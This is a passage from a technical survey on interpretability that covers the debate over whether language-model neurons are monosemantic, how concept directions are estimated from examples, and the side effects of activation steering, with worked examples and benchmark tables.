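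In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's role expands during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

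The essay is informal, and some experts were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a story in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

More systematic studies have had similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short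 description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. However, some neurons combined unrelated functions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons a model needs on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose about twentyfold. If each active neuron counts as an active concept, k grows with the model, and the readout noise of √(k/d) under random mixing goes down only if the width grows faster still.

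In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though these mostly represented related concepts.

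These findings count against a random choice of A in the space of neurons, where each concept would be a random pattern spread over many unrelated neurons. They count less against a random A in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 output vectors share the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, these vectors could not all be orthogonal. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues for compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, mainly because superposition in both places would cause too much interference and the residual stream needs the compression more.

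Overlap in the residual stream may not be random, however, because neurons that add related concepts may have similar output vectors. These vectors are part of the model's weights, so researchers can compute their Gram matrix without training a dictionary and compare it with the random value of 1/√d.

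## How concept directions are estimated and what else they pick up

Researchers estimate the direction for a concept such as politeness or refusal from examples, because they cannot read it directly from the weights as they can a neuron's output vector. If the linear model h = Az + b + noise is correct, we can derive what each estimation method returns, which is rarely the concept direction alone.

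### Difference in means

Collect some positive texts, which show the concept, and some negative texts, which do not. Let z̄₊ and z̄₋ be the average lists of latent coefficients in the two sets. The average activations are Az̄₊ + b and Az̄₋ + b, each plus some averaged noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

v = A(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + noise = Δ_1 a_1 + Δ_2 a_2 + … + Δ_m a_m + noise,

where Δ_i is the amount by which the average coefficient of concept i is higher in the positive texts. The offset b cancels, and the noise shrinks as the sets grow, provided it is unrelated to the label. What remains is a sum over every concept that differs between the two sets, each in proportion to its own shift.

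Suppose the positive texts are one unit more polite than the negative ones, but also 0.3 units more formal. Then v = a_polite + 0.3 a_formal, and steering by five units of politeness also adds 1.5 units of formality. This problem is separate from overlap because it occurs even if the two directions are perpendicular. It is also hard to notice, since the cosine between v and the politeness direction is still 0.96 in the perpendicular case. A low cosine can also come from many shifts that are individually harmless. If a hundred other concepts each shift by 0.1 units along perpendicular directions, the cosine falls to 0.71.

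Some of these shifts are due to sampling noise. With n independent texts in each set, an unrelated concept with standard deviation σ shifts by about σ√(2/n), which is 0.2 for σ = 1 and n = 50. More data reduces these shifts, but not shifts caused by a real association, such as polite texts being more formal in the researchers' source.

Without a negative set, b does not cancel either. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and used the logit lens to find the tokens closest to each average. The top five were the same for all three genres and included "enormous" and "fateful". After the average activation on general training text was subtracted, the tokens closest to the fantasy vector included "enchanted" and "magical". In GPT-J-6B, the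 same subtraction raised the accuracy of function vectors at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7% over six tasks.

The choice of positive texts still determines what else the vector picks up. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments less toxically. Vectors from "loving" texts and from non-toxic comments both reduced toxicity, but only the "loving" vector made the continuations much more positive.

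*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) proposes a variant that scales the difference within each pair of texts to length one before summing the differences. Length is measured either in the ordinary way or with the causal inner product. The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the concept direction if the pair differences scatter symmetrically around it. The scaling limits the influence of pairs with large accidental differences, but it would not remove an extra 0.3 units of formality present in every pair.

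### Patterns and filters

A probe answers a different question. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of training one, multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹v.

This is the best linear classifier if the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. It gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, because a small shift there is easier to detect.

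*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why a probe vector can mislead. The paper is about brain recordings, but it uses the same model, a weighted sum plus noise. It calls the vector that a signal contributes to the recording the signal's pattern, which corresponds to the concept direction here. It calls the vector that extracts the signal a filter, which corresponds to the probe vector.

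Their example has two channels. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel and the pattern is (1, 0). The variances within each class are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The best filter points along (1, 2). The second channel contains no information about the class, but the filter gives it twice the weight of the first because it helps cancel the first channel's noise. The filter's reading correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

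Steering with this filter by the full gap between the classes means adding (0.6, 1.2) to the activation. This moves the first channel by 0.6 instead of 3, and the second by about three standard deviations instead of not at all. The classifier would assign the result to the target class, even though it looks like neither class.

The same thing happens to confounds. If concept directions are perpendicular and coefficients vary independently within each class, the filter's weight on each direction is the shift divided by the variance. For example, politeness with a shift of 1 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1. Formality with a shift of 0.3 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of only 0.075, so the filter suppresses this confound. But if the positive texts use British spelling slightly more often, with a shift of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, spelling gets a weight of 5, and steering with this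 filter would mostly change the spelling.

One can convert a filter back into a pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which used the method of Haufe and colleagues to see which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder, gives the formula. For a single filter it is

a = Σ_h w / s²,

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the data and s² is the variance of the filter's readings. With equally many examples in each class, the two-channel filter gives exactly (1, 0). For linear discriminant analysis, the conversion always returns the difference in means up to scale. It therefore undoes the distortion from Σ⁻¹, but the 0.3 units of formality come back as well.

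### What a sparse autoencoder's decoder returns

A sparse autoencoder has both kinds of vector. Its encoder holds filters, and the columns of its decoder D are supposed to be patterns. For given coefficients ẑ, the decoder that minimises the squared error is a least-squares fit. If the noise is unrelated to ẑ, this gives

D = A Cov(z, ẑ) Cov(ẑ)⁻¹.

If the encoder recovers the true coefficients (ẑ = z), the two covariances cancel and D = A, however strongly the concepts are correlated. A difference in means lacks this property because it amounts to a regression on one label, while the decoder is a regression on all the features at once. If formality has its own feature, the politeness direction doesn't pick up the effect of formality.

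This advantage depends on the encoder. If the dictionary has no feature for formality, the decoder direction for politeness absorbs the part of formality that politeness predicts. If the autoencoder has learned one direction for "pet plus dog", researchers get that mixture. They also have to pick the right feature from tens of thousands, usually by its automatically generated label.

### AxBench

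*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts, using two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. The concepts came from the labels of features in GemmaScope, Google's published autoencoders for these models. Each supervised method had 144 training texts per concept, half of them positive examples.

For detection, Wu and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one. Some of the negative test texts used a related word in a different sense. For steering, they applied each vector at 14 strengths while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated the concept's presence, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 2 each, and the score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The averages over the four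 layers were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference in means, as the distinction between patterns and filters predicts. Part of the gap may come from how Wu and colleagues set the steering strengths, which were proportional to the largest reading along each vector. A filter along low-variance directions has small readings, so its steering strengths were also smaller, and the choice among 14 strengths may not have made up for that.

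The autoencoder results show the same split between detection and steering. Choosing the feature by how well its encoder detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor scores to the labels, which tend to describe particular words instead of abstract ideas.

ReFT-r1, the new method in the paper, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce texts that contain it. It steered much better than the difference in means, though prompting the model to include the concept worked best. Steering better doesn't make the vector a better estimate of the concept direction, because training on outputs can favour any vector that has the desired effect on the later layers.

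The training data are also confounded, because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negative ones. The difference in means must therefore include whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it exploits statistical biases in generated text.

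### Directions up to a linear mixture

Better data would remove such confounds, but there is a second problem that no amount of data solves by itself. As Yao and colleagues point out, mixtures of the true directions can reconstruct every activation equally well. If a method learns the matrix Q = AL, where L is some invertible matrix, adding its k-th vector q_k gives

h + q_k = A(z + L_k) + b,

where L_k is the k-th column of L. Every concept with a nonzero entry in that column moves. If q_1 is a_polite + 0.5 a_formal, each unit of it adds half a unit of formality, even if politeness and formality were completely uncorrelated in the training texts.

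Results that recover concepts "up to a linear transformation" are less useful for steering than they may sound. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove that n + 2 datasets can be enough to recover n one-dimensional concepts, if the datasets differ suitably in which concepts they select for. They define a concept by the value of an inner product with a hidden representation, and they recover that value up to shift and scale. This makes it possible to read the concept from a representation, but it does not determine which way to move the representation to change that concept alone.

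### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) remove most of this ambiguity by modelling differences between activations. They use pairs of texts that differ in several concepts and agree on the rest, without labels for which concepts differ. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in judgement, colour and texture, but not in shape or object. The autoencoder represents the difference between the two activations with as few concept changes as possible.

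Write V for the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs. The theory makes four assumptions:

- The activation is exactly Az, with no noise. The difference between two activations is then A times the difference between their coefficients, and concepts that never change within a pair drop out.
- The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V can contain at most d concepts.
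- The changes span all of V, meaning that no combination of these concepts stays fixed in every pair.
- For each concept in V, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them change all the others. The sizes of the changes also follow a continuous distribution.

The fourth assumption can hold even if every pair changes more than one concept. For example, it holds for politeness, formality and length if some pairs change politeness and formality, some change formality and length, and some change politeness and length. It fails if politeness and formality always change together. The two can be correlated, so that texts that gain politeness usually gain formality too, as long as some pairs change only one of the two and other pairs change only the other.

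Under the first proposition, which uses the first three assumptions and no sparsity, perfect reconstruction recovers the directions in V up to an invertible matrix L, which leaves the problem described above. The second proposition adds the fourth assumption and limits the average number of nonzero learned changes to the true average, so L can only reorder and rescale the directions.

The argument for the second proposition is that mixing concepts in one direction makes the coefficients less sparse. If a learned direction combines politeness and formality, a second direction is needed to cancel the formality whenever only politeness changes. The mixture uses fewer coefficients only for pairs where politeness and formality change in exactly the right ratio, and such pairs have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Any real mixture therefore uses more coefficients on average than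 the limit allows.

Practice departs from this. Training replaces the number of nonzero changes with the sum of their absolute values, and nobody knows the right limit in advance. Joshi and colleagues also say that one can pair any two prompts from a dataset. With varied text, this could put nearly every concept into V, and the second assumption then fails if there are more concepts than dimensions.

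They tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B. The score is the average correlation between each labelled concept and its matching learned coefficient, with 1 as the maximum:

| Data | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Two concepts that may change together | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
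| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |

The result for correlated concepts is the most relevant, because other methods should mix directions when concepts are correlated. Ordinary autoencoders trained from scratch scored between 0.50 and 0.55 there, no better than GemmaScope. On the four realistic datasets, the advantage over GemmaScope is smaller, and the supervised probe scores highest on all four.

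To assess steering, Joshi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each learned vector and the real difference between two activations whose texts differed in one concept. The similarity was generally higher where the scores in the table were higher. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words about occupations, transferred well to words for household objects. In generated text, their gender vector produced mostly female pronouns at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's did.

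When the autoencoder had more coefficients than there were concepts in V, the correlation score fell substantially but the steering cosines rose, which fits the theory badly. Identifiability may thus be sufficient for a good steering vector, but these cosines don't seem to depend mainly on it. A steering vector's cosine with the target difference also doesn't show which other concepts make up the rest of the vector.

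### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a perfectly identified direction may not be the only one that steers in the desired way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's behaviour determines the vector behind it. For a small strength s, adding sv to an activation changes the output scores by approximately

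sJv,

where J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Jv_0 = 0, the later layers ignore v_0, and v and v + v_0 have the same effect. Whenever such a v_0 exists there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

This is compatible with the propositions of Joshi and colleagues because they determine a direction from activations on natural text, while Venkatesh and Kurapath use only the effect on the output. Activations can distinguish two vectors that have the same effect on the later layers.

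The proof is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per dimension, so it has far more rows than columns, and its shape doesn't force it to map any nonzero direction to zero. J also changes from text to text, and it would have to map v_0 to zero on all of them. Finally, the approximation only holds near the original activation, so steering can itself make the output depend on a direction that had no effect before. Suppose the later layers compute x + ReLU(x + y − 1) from a two-dimensional activation (x, y). Near the origin, the output doesn't depend on y. Starting from the origin, adding s(1, 0) or s(1, 1) gives the same output up to s = 0.5, but at s = 1 the outputs are 1 and 2.

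To estimate how many directions have no effect on the later layers, Venkatesh and Kurapath looked at how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found between 57 and 63 effective dimensions out of 4,096. But in any model, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions around their mean. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which activations rarely vary are the same ones that have no effect on the later layers.

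The main experiment added a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in trait scores was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, below the paper's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. The random-mixing model predicts similarly small differences even without any ignored directions, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given probe and so hardly changes any one trait, though it may still change the output as a whole.

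The paper's own measurements of the output scores indicate that the perpendicular vector does affect the later layers. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the scores 0.54 to 0.84 times as much as the steering vector did in Llama, and 0.85 to 1.05 times as much in Qwen. If it had no effect on the later layers, these ratios would be zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, which divides the change from adding the perpendicular vector by the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. They get 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one is a move √2 times as long as adding one, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if the later layers responded equally to all directions. In Qwen it is between 0.67 and 0.73, which gives no evidence of ignored directions in that model.

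The equivalence is also weaker in some other tests. Over 50 random directions, the average difference for sentiment was 0.27 standard deviations in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In a comparison across prompt types, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to a noisy classifier, but the measure already divides by the standard deviation, so noise alone should not inflate it systematically.

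They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores after steering differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This small difference is informative only if both vectors changed the trait considerably relative to no steering. In AxBench, the principal component steered less than half as well as the difference in means.

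The defensible conclusion is narrower than the theorem suggests. Two vectors that change a trait equally may affect the rest of the output very differently, so changing the trait successfully does not identify a unique direction.

### Removing nuisance concepts

The most direct remedy for a confound is to balance the data so that its shift Δ is zero. If researchers know the nuisance direction u, a unit vector, they can instead remove it from the steering vector by replacing v with v − (u·v)u. This removes exactly the confound's contribution only if the concept and nuisance directions are perpendicular. For example, if the politeness and formality directions are unit vectors with an inner product of 0.2, the projection of v = a_polite + 0.3 a_formal onto the formality direction is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Removing it leaves a_polite − 0.2 a_formal, which has zero projection onto the formality direction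 but lowers the formality latent by 0.2 for each unit it adds to the politeness latent. Subtracting 0.3 a_formal instead would have left only a_polite.

Other methods try to separate the concept from nuisance features without labels for the nuisance. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder and find the features that best separate positive from negative texts relative to their variance. They multiply those features by 10 to 100 and rebuild the activations before computing the steering vector. On six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate rose from 19% to 26% for the difference in means and from 10% to 19% for probes. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so many of the individual gains amount to a few prompts. The procedure suppresses features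 that differ between the two sets by chance, but it would also amplify a formality feature that reliably separates them.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use other concepts as a reference. They start with δ, the mean activation for the target concept minus the average of the means for all concepts in the dataset. For each concept c they compute the scatter matrix S_c, which measures how far that concept's activations spread from the common average in every direction. They then form

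M = S_target − r × (average S_c over the other concepts)

and keep the k eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. These are directions along which the target's activations spread more than r times as much as those of other concepts, or come closest to it. The steering vector is the projection of δ onto them.

This reduces a confound when the confound varies more in ordinary texts than the target does, which is plausible for topic or length but not guaranteed. For example, suppose politeness is the target, formality is the confound, their directions are perpendicular, and δ = (1, 0.3). Their variances within every concept's texts are 0.5 and 1, the mean shifts of the other concepts are ignored, and one eigenvector is kept. With r = 1, the common variances cancel and the direction stays (1, 0.3). It becomes about (1, 0.15) with r = 3 and about (1, 0.06) with r = 10. If the variances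 are swapped, so that politeness varies more than formality, r = 3 gives about (1, 1.16), which makes the confound larger than the target.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a confound, drawing about 90% of the examples for ten AxBench concepts from one topic. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction was 0.85 without the projection and 0.07 with it. Without the projection, the skew reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by explicitly removing the known topic direction.

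On ordinary AxBench data, the full method scored 0.78 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.31 and 0.48 for the difference in means. The full method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. Its scores come from choosing r and k separately for each concept. With r = 1 and k = 32 throughout, its AxBench scores were 0.61 and 0.70, still well above the difference in means. Prompting scored higher on AxBench, at 0.97 and 1.03, but not on the tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

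In Xenos and colleagues' experiments, performance improved markedly with the first five to ten reference concepts, peaked at 20 and was lower at 50, perhaps because a larger pool contains concepts related to the target. Penalising the spread of a related concept can remove part of the target. If formality changes only in the polite texts, and always by the same amount, the data contain no variation that could separate formality from politeness. The shift autoencoder's fourth assumption rules out this case, but a researcher who has only the texts and no list of concepts cannot check that assumption directly.

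## What adding a direction does to the other coefficients

If steering replaces the activation h by h′ = h + αv, the probe for concept j gives

b_j·h′ = b_j·h + α b_j·v,

so its readout changes by α b_j·v. This change does not depend on h. It is the same for every text and every token, doubles when the strength doubles, and reverses when α changes sign. Projections follow the same rule with a_j in place of b_j.

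The identity holds only at the layer where the steering happens. Adding a vector always raises the activation's inner product with that vector, but the effect on the generated text can be the opposite. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that some directions in attention-head outputs detect a concept well but suppress it in the text when added and promote it when subtracted.

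### Adding a direction or its probe

Suppose no concept direction is a weighted sum of the others, which requires m ≤ d. The Gram matrix G then has an inverse, and every concept has an exact probe. The shortest exact probes are

b_i = Σ_k (G⁻¹)_ki a_k.

With these probes, b_i·a_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and b_i·b_j is the corresponding entry of G⁻¹. Substituting into the identity gives two mirror-image cases:

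| Vector added | Change in latent coefficient j | Change in projection j |
|---|---|---|
| α a_i | α if j = i, otherwise 0 | α G_ji |
| α b_i | α (G⁻¹)_ji | α if j = i, otherwise 0 |

In the example with cats and happiness, G has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, while G⁻¹ has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 elsewhere. The activation starts with two units of cat and one of happy:

| | Activation | Latent coefficients (cat, happy) | Projections (cat, happy) |
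|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (2.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (2.6, 2.2) |
| After adding a_1 | (3.6, 0.8) | (3, 1) | (3.6, 2.8) |
| After adding b_1 | (3.6, 0.05) | (3.56, 0.06) | (3.6, 2.2) |

Adding the cat direction changed only the cat coefficient, while adding the cat probe reduced the happiness coefficient almost to zero. Someone who measured projections would instead conclude that adding the direction made the text happier and that adding the probe had no side effect.

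*The Information Geometry of Softmax* points out one reason to add a probe vector: it is the shortest move, in Euclidean distance, that brings a readout to a chosen value. To raise the cat readout by 1, one can add a_1, which has length 1, or a scaled-down b_1, (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8 but also lowers happiness by 0.6.

The paper proposes minimising the change in the model's next-token probabilities instead of the distance. At the last layer, each small step Δh then solves

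C_h Δh = ε b_i,

where ε is a small step size and C_h is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the current probabilities of their tokens. The causal inner product converts a probe into a concept direction in much the same way, but with one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary. In Gemma 3 4B, this "dual steering" preserved the probabilities of unrelated tokens better than adding the same vector directly. Direct addition often worked fairly well too when the vector was a difference in mean activations, which is what one would expect if such a vector is closer to a concept direction than to a probe.

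Whether a_i or b_i is the better vector to add depends on how later layers read the activation. If a later layer takes the inner product of the activation with a weight vector r, adding αv changes the result by α r·v. Adding a_i leaves the other concepts unchanged when the weight vectors resemble exact probes, while adding b_i does so when they point along the concept directions, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The difference between these two cases can be extreme. In the construction by Garg and colleagues where all concept directions nearly coincide, adding one direction raises the projections onto all the others almost as much as the projection onto itself, but hardly changes the other readouts.

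### More concepts than dimensions

When the number of concepts m exceeds the number of dimensions d, there cannot be exact probes for all of them. Such probes would make the matrix of responses b_j·a_i an identity matrix of rank m, but this matrix has rank at most d. G also has no inverse.

One part of the result survives. Write e_i for the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then

Az + αa_i = A(z + αe_i),

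so the steered activation is exactly the one that a text would have if concept i had a higher coefficient and all the others stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues use this argument to show that each decoder column of their shift autoencoder changes a single concept, if the column is correctly identified. The argument works for any number of concepts.

However, other lists of coefficients can produce the same activation. In the earlier case of three concepts in two dimensions, with directions along the axes and the diagonal, a text with one unit of the second concept has activation (0, 1). Adding one unit of the first gives (1, 1), which is also √2 ≈ 1.41 units of the third concept alone. With a method that selects the sparsest list, steering would appear to have replaced the second concept with the third.

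As in compressed sensing, sparsity rules this out if every set of 2K or fewer directions is linearly independent, because an activation then has at most one explanation with K or fewer active concepts. Steering along one direction activates at most one more concept, so z + αe_i is still the sparsest explanation if the text had fewer than K active concepts before steering. The two-dimensional example doesn't meet this condition, because K is 1 and the text already had one active concept.

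One can also seek exact probes for only a few chosen concepts, much as Joshi and colleagues consider only the concepts that vary within their pairs. Exact probes exist for any set of at most d independent directions, but they still respond to concepts outside the set. For example, if a third concept has the direction (0, 1), each unit of it lowers the cat readout by 0.75 and raises the happy readout by 1.25.

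### Side effects under random mixing

If the directions are random, we can predict the size of the side effects. Suppose there are a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each used as its own probe, and we add a vector of length 10 along one of them. Every other readout changes by 10 times the overlap between its direction and the one we added. A typical overlap is 1/64, so a typical change is about 0.16.

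The largest change is not much bigger. The largest absolute value among m Gaussian variables averages at most √(2 log 2m) standard deviations. For a million variables, this bound is about 5.4 standard deviations, or 0.84. The actual average is closer to 0.78.

Small as they are, the changes add up across concepts. Their squares sum to about

10⁶ × 10²/4,096 ≈ 24,400,

which is 244 times the squared length of the steering vector. In general the factor is m/d. Averaged over all possible steering directions, it is exactly m/d for any set of unit concept directions, random or not, so a better arrangement could only move the disturbance from some steering vectors to others.

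Whether this matters depends on how close the readouts already are to a threshold. In the earlier example with fifty active concepts and a threshold of 0.5, the steering vector raises the readout noise from 0.11 to √(150/4,096) ≈ 0.19, and false detections from about three to about 4,500 per million. Unlike noise from the text, which varies from token to token, the steering vector's contribution is constant, so it raises the readouts of the same concepts at every position and later layers cannot average it out.

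If side effects come from random overlap, they should be unrelated to meaning, positive as often as negative, and smaller in wider models. With structured overlap, by contrast, the coefficient of a related concept whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the steered direction would change by 3, well beyond the largest of a million random changes.

### Vectors that contain other concepts

So far v has been a single concept direction or its probe. A vector estimated from examples usually also contains whatever else differed between the two sets of texts, so v = Σ_i Δ_i a_i. If each probe gives 1 on its own direction, adding αv changes readout j by

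αΔ_j + α Σ_{i≠j} Δ_i (b_j·a_i).

The first term is contamination and the second is interference. With v = a_polite + 0.3 a_formal and α = 10, contamination raises the formality coefficient by 3, about 19 times the typical effect of random overlap in 4,096 dimensions. If a concept's average coefficient differs by only 0.1 units between the sets, contamination changes that coefficient by 1.

Contamination, unlike interference, doesn't shrink as models get wider. An exact probe wouldn't remove it either, because the formality coefficient really has risen. In the cat example, adding a_1 + 0.3 a_2 raises the latent coefficients by 1 and 0.3 and the projections by 1.18 and 0.9. Overlap accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 and contamination for 0.3, but you can't work out that split from the projection alone.

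### Several concepts at once

To steer several concepts, one can add a weighted sum of vectors, Σ_k w_k v_k. This changes readout j by Σ_k w_k (b_j·v_k), the sum of the separate effects. At the steered layer, the vectors do not interact, and the order in which they are added does not matter.

If the concept directions v_k are independent, adding Σ_k w_k v_k changes each latent coefficient by exactly w_k, so no correction is needed for these. However, it changes the projections by Gw. To change the projections by w instead, one can use the weights G⁻¹w, which is equivalent to adding the probe vectors b_k with weights w_k.

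Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested this correction in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They wanted a model's answers about climate policy to emphasise one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or ethics towards future generations. Their main vectors were differences in means between answers with and without a persona that held the value. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors of this kind had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another.

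The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and 200 questions. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one. The target effect is how often the steered answer put more emphasis on the requested value, and spillover is the same figure averaged over the other three values. A vector with no effect would score 50% on both. The net effect is the difference:

| Vectors | Weights | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
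|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | w | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Difference in means | G⁻¹w | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| First principal component | w | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7% |
| First principal component | G⁻¹w | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8% |

For the difference in means, most of the improvement comes from spillover falling below 50%. Without the correction, the other values were on average no more prominent than in the unsteered answers, so there was little spillover to remove. The correction made them less prominent than in those answers, which is also a side effect. Pan and colleagues count this as a success, but a user who wants the other values unchanged might not. With principal components, the correction increased the target effect and left the other values unchanged.

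A simple model reproduces the first pattern. Suppose each vector is one unit of its own concept plus two units of a shared component, such as being opinionated, and that the concepts and the shared component are all perpendicular. Any two vectors then have a cosine of 0.8, and adding one of them adds two units of the shared component for every unit of the target. With four vectors, correcting with the inverse Gram matrix reduces the shared component to 0.15 units per unit of the target, but it also lowers each of the other three concepts by 0.31 units. The correction is therefore useful against contamination that all the vectors share.

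The corrected method also needs a longer vector. With four vectors at cosines of 0.8, raising one projection by 1 without moving the other three takes a vector of length 1.96. The problem gets worse as vectors are added. Pan and colleagues track it with the condition number of G (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue), which rose from 24 with four values to 330 with twelve. A high condition number means small errors in the estimated directions can cause large errors in the weights. Even so, the corrected method kept a net effect of 17.8% with twelve values, while plain steering fell slightly below zero with eight and ten.

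In a separate test on medical ethics, the correction raised the net effect by 11.7 percentage points, but its gains in two other models were smaller. For the difference in means, it raised the net effect from 1.0% to 3.4% on 100 questions in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 4.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B. In the main experiment, the corrected vector for the value "future generations" had a target effect of 48.8%, so it failed to promote that value. Asking for the value in the prompt gave a net effect of 16.9%, not significantly different from 14.0%, and combining the prompt with corrected steering gave 27.7%. Judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, although a second judge model gave similar averages.

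Pan and colleagues describe probe vectors as causally inert, but without any correction the vectors had a target effect of 55.5% and a net effect of 5.8%, almost the same as for the uncorrected difference in means.

### Setting values instead of adding vectors

A different approach is to choose the final value instead of the size of the push. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, first do this with projections. For a unit vector u and a target t, they replace h by

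h′ = h + (t − u·h) u,

which gives every activation the same projection t.

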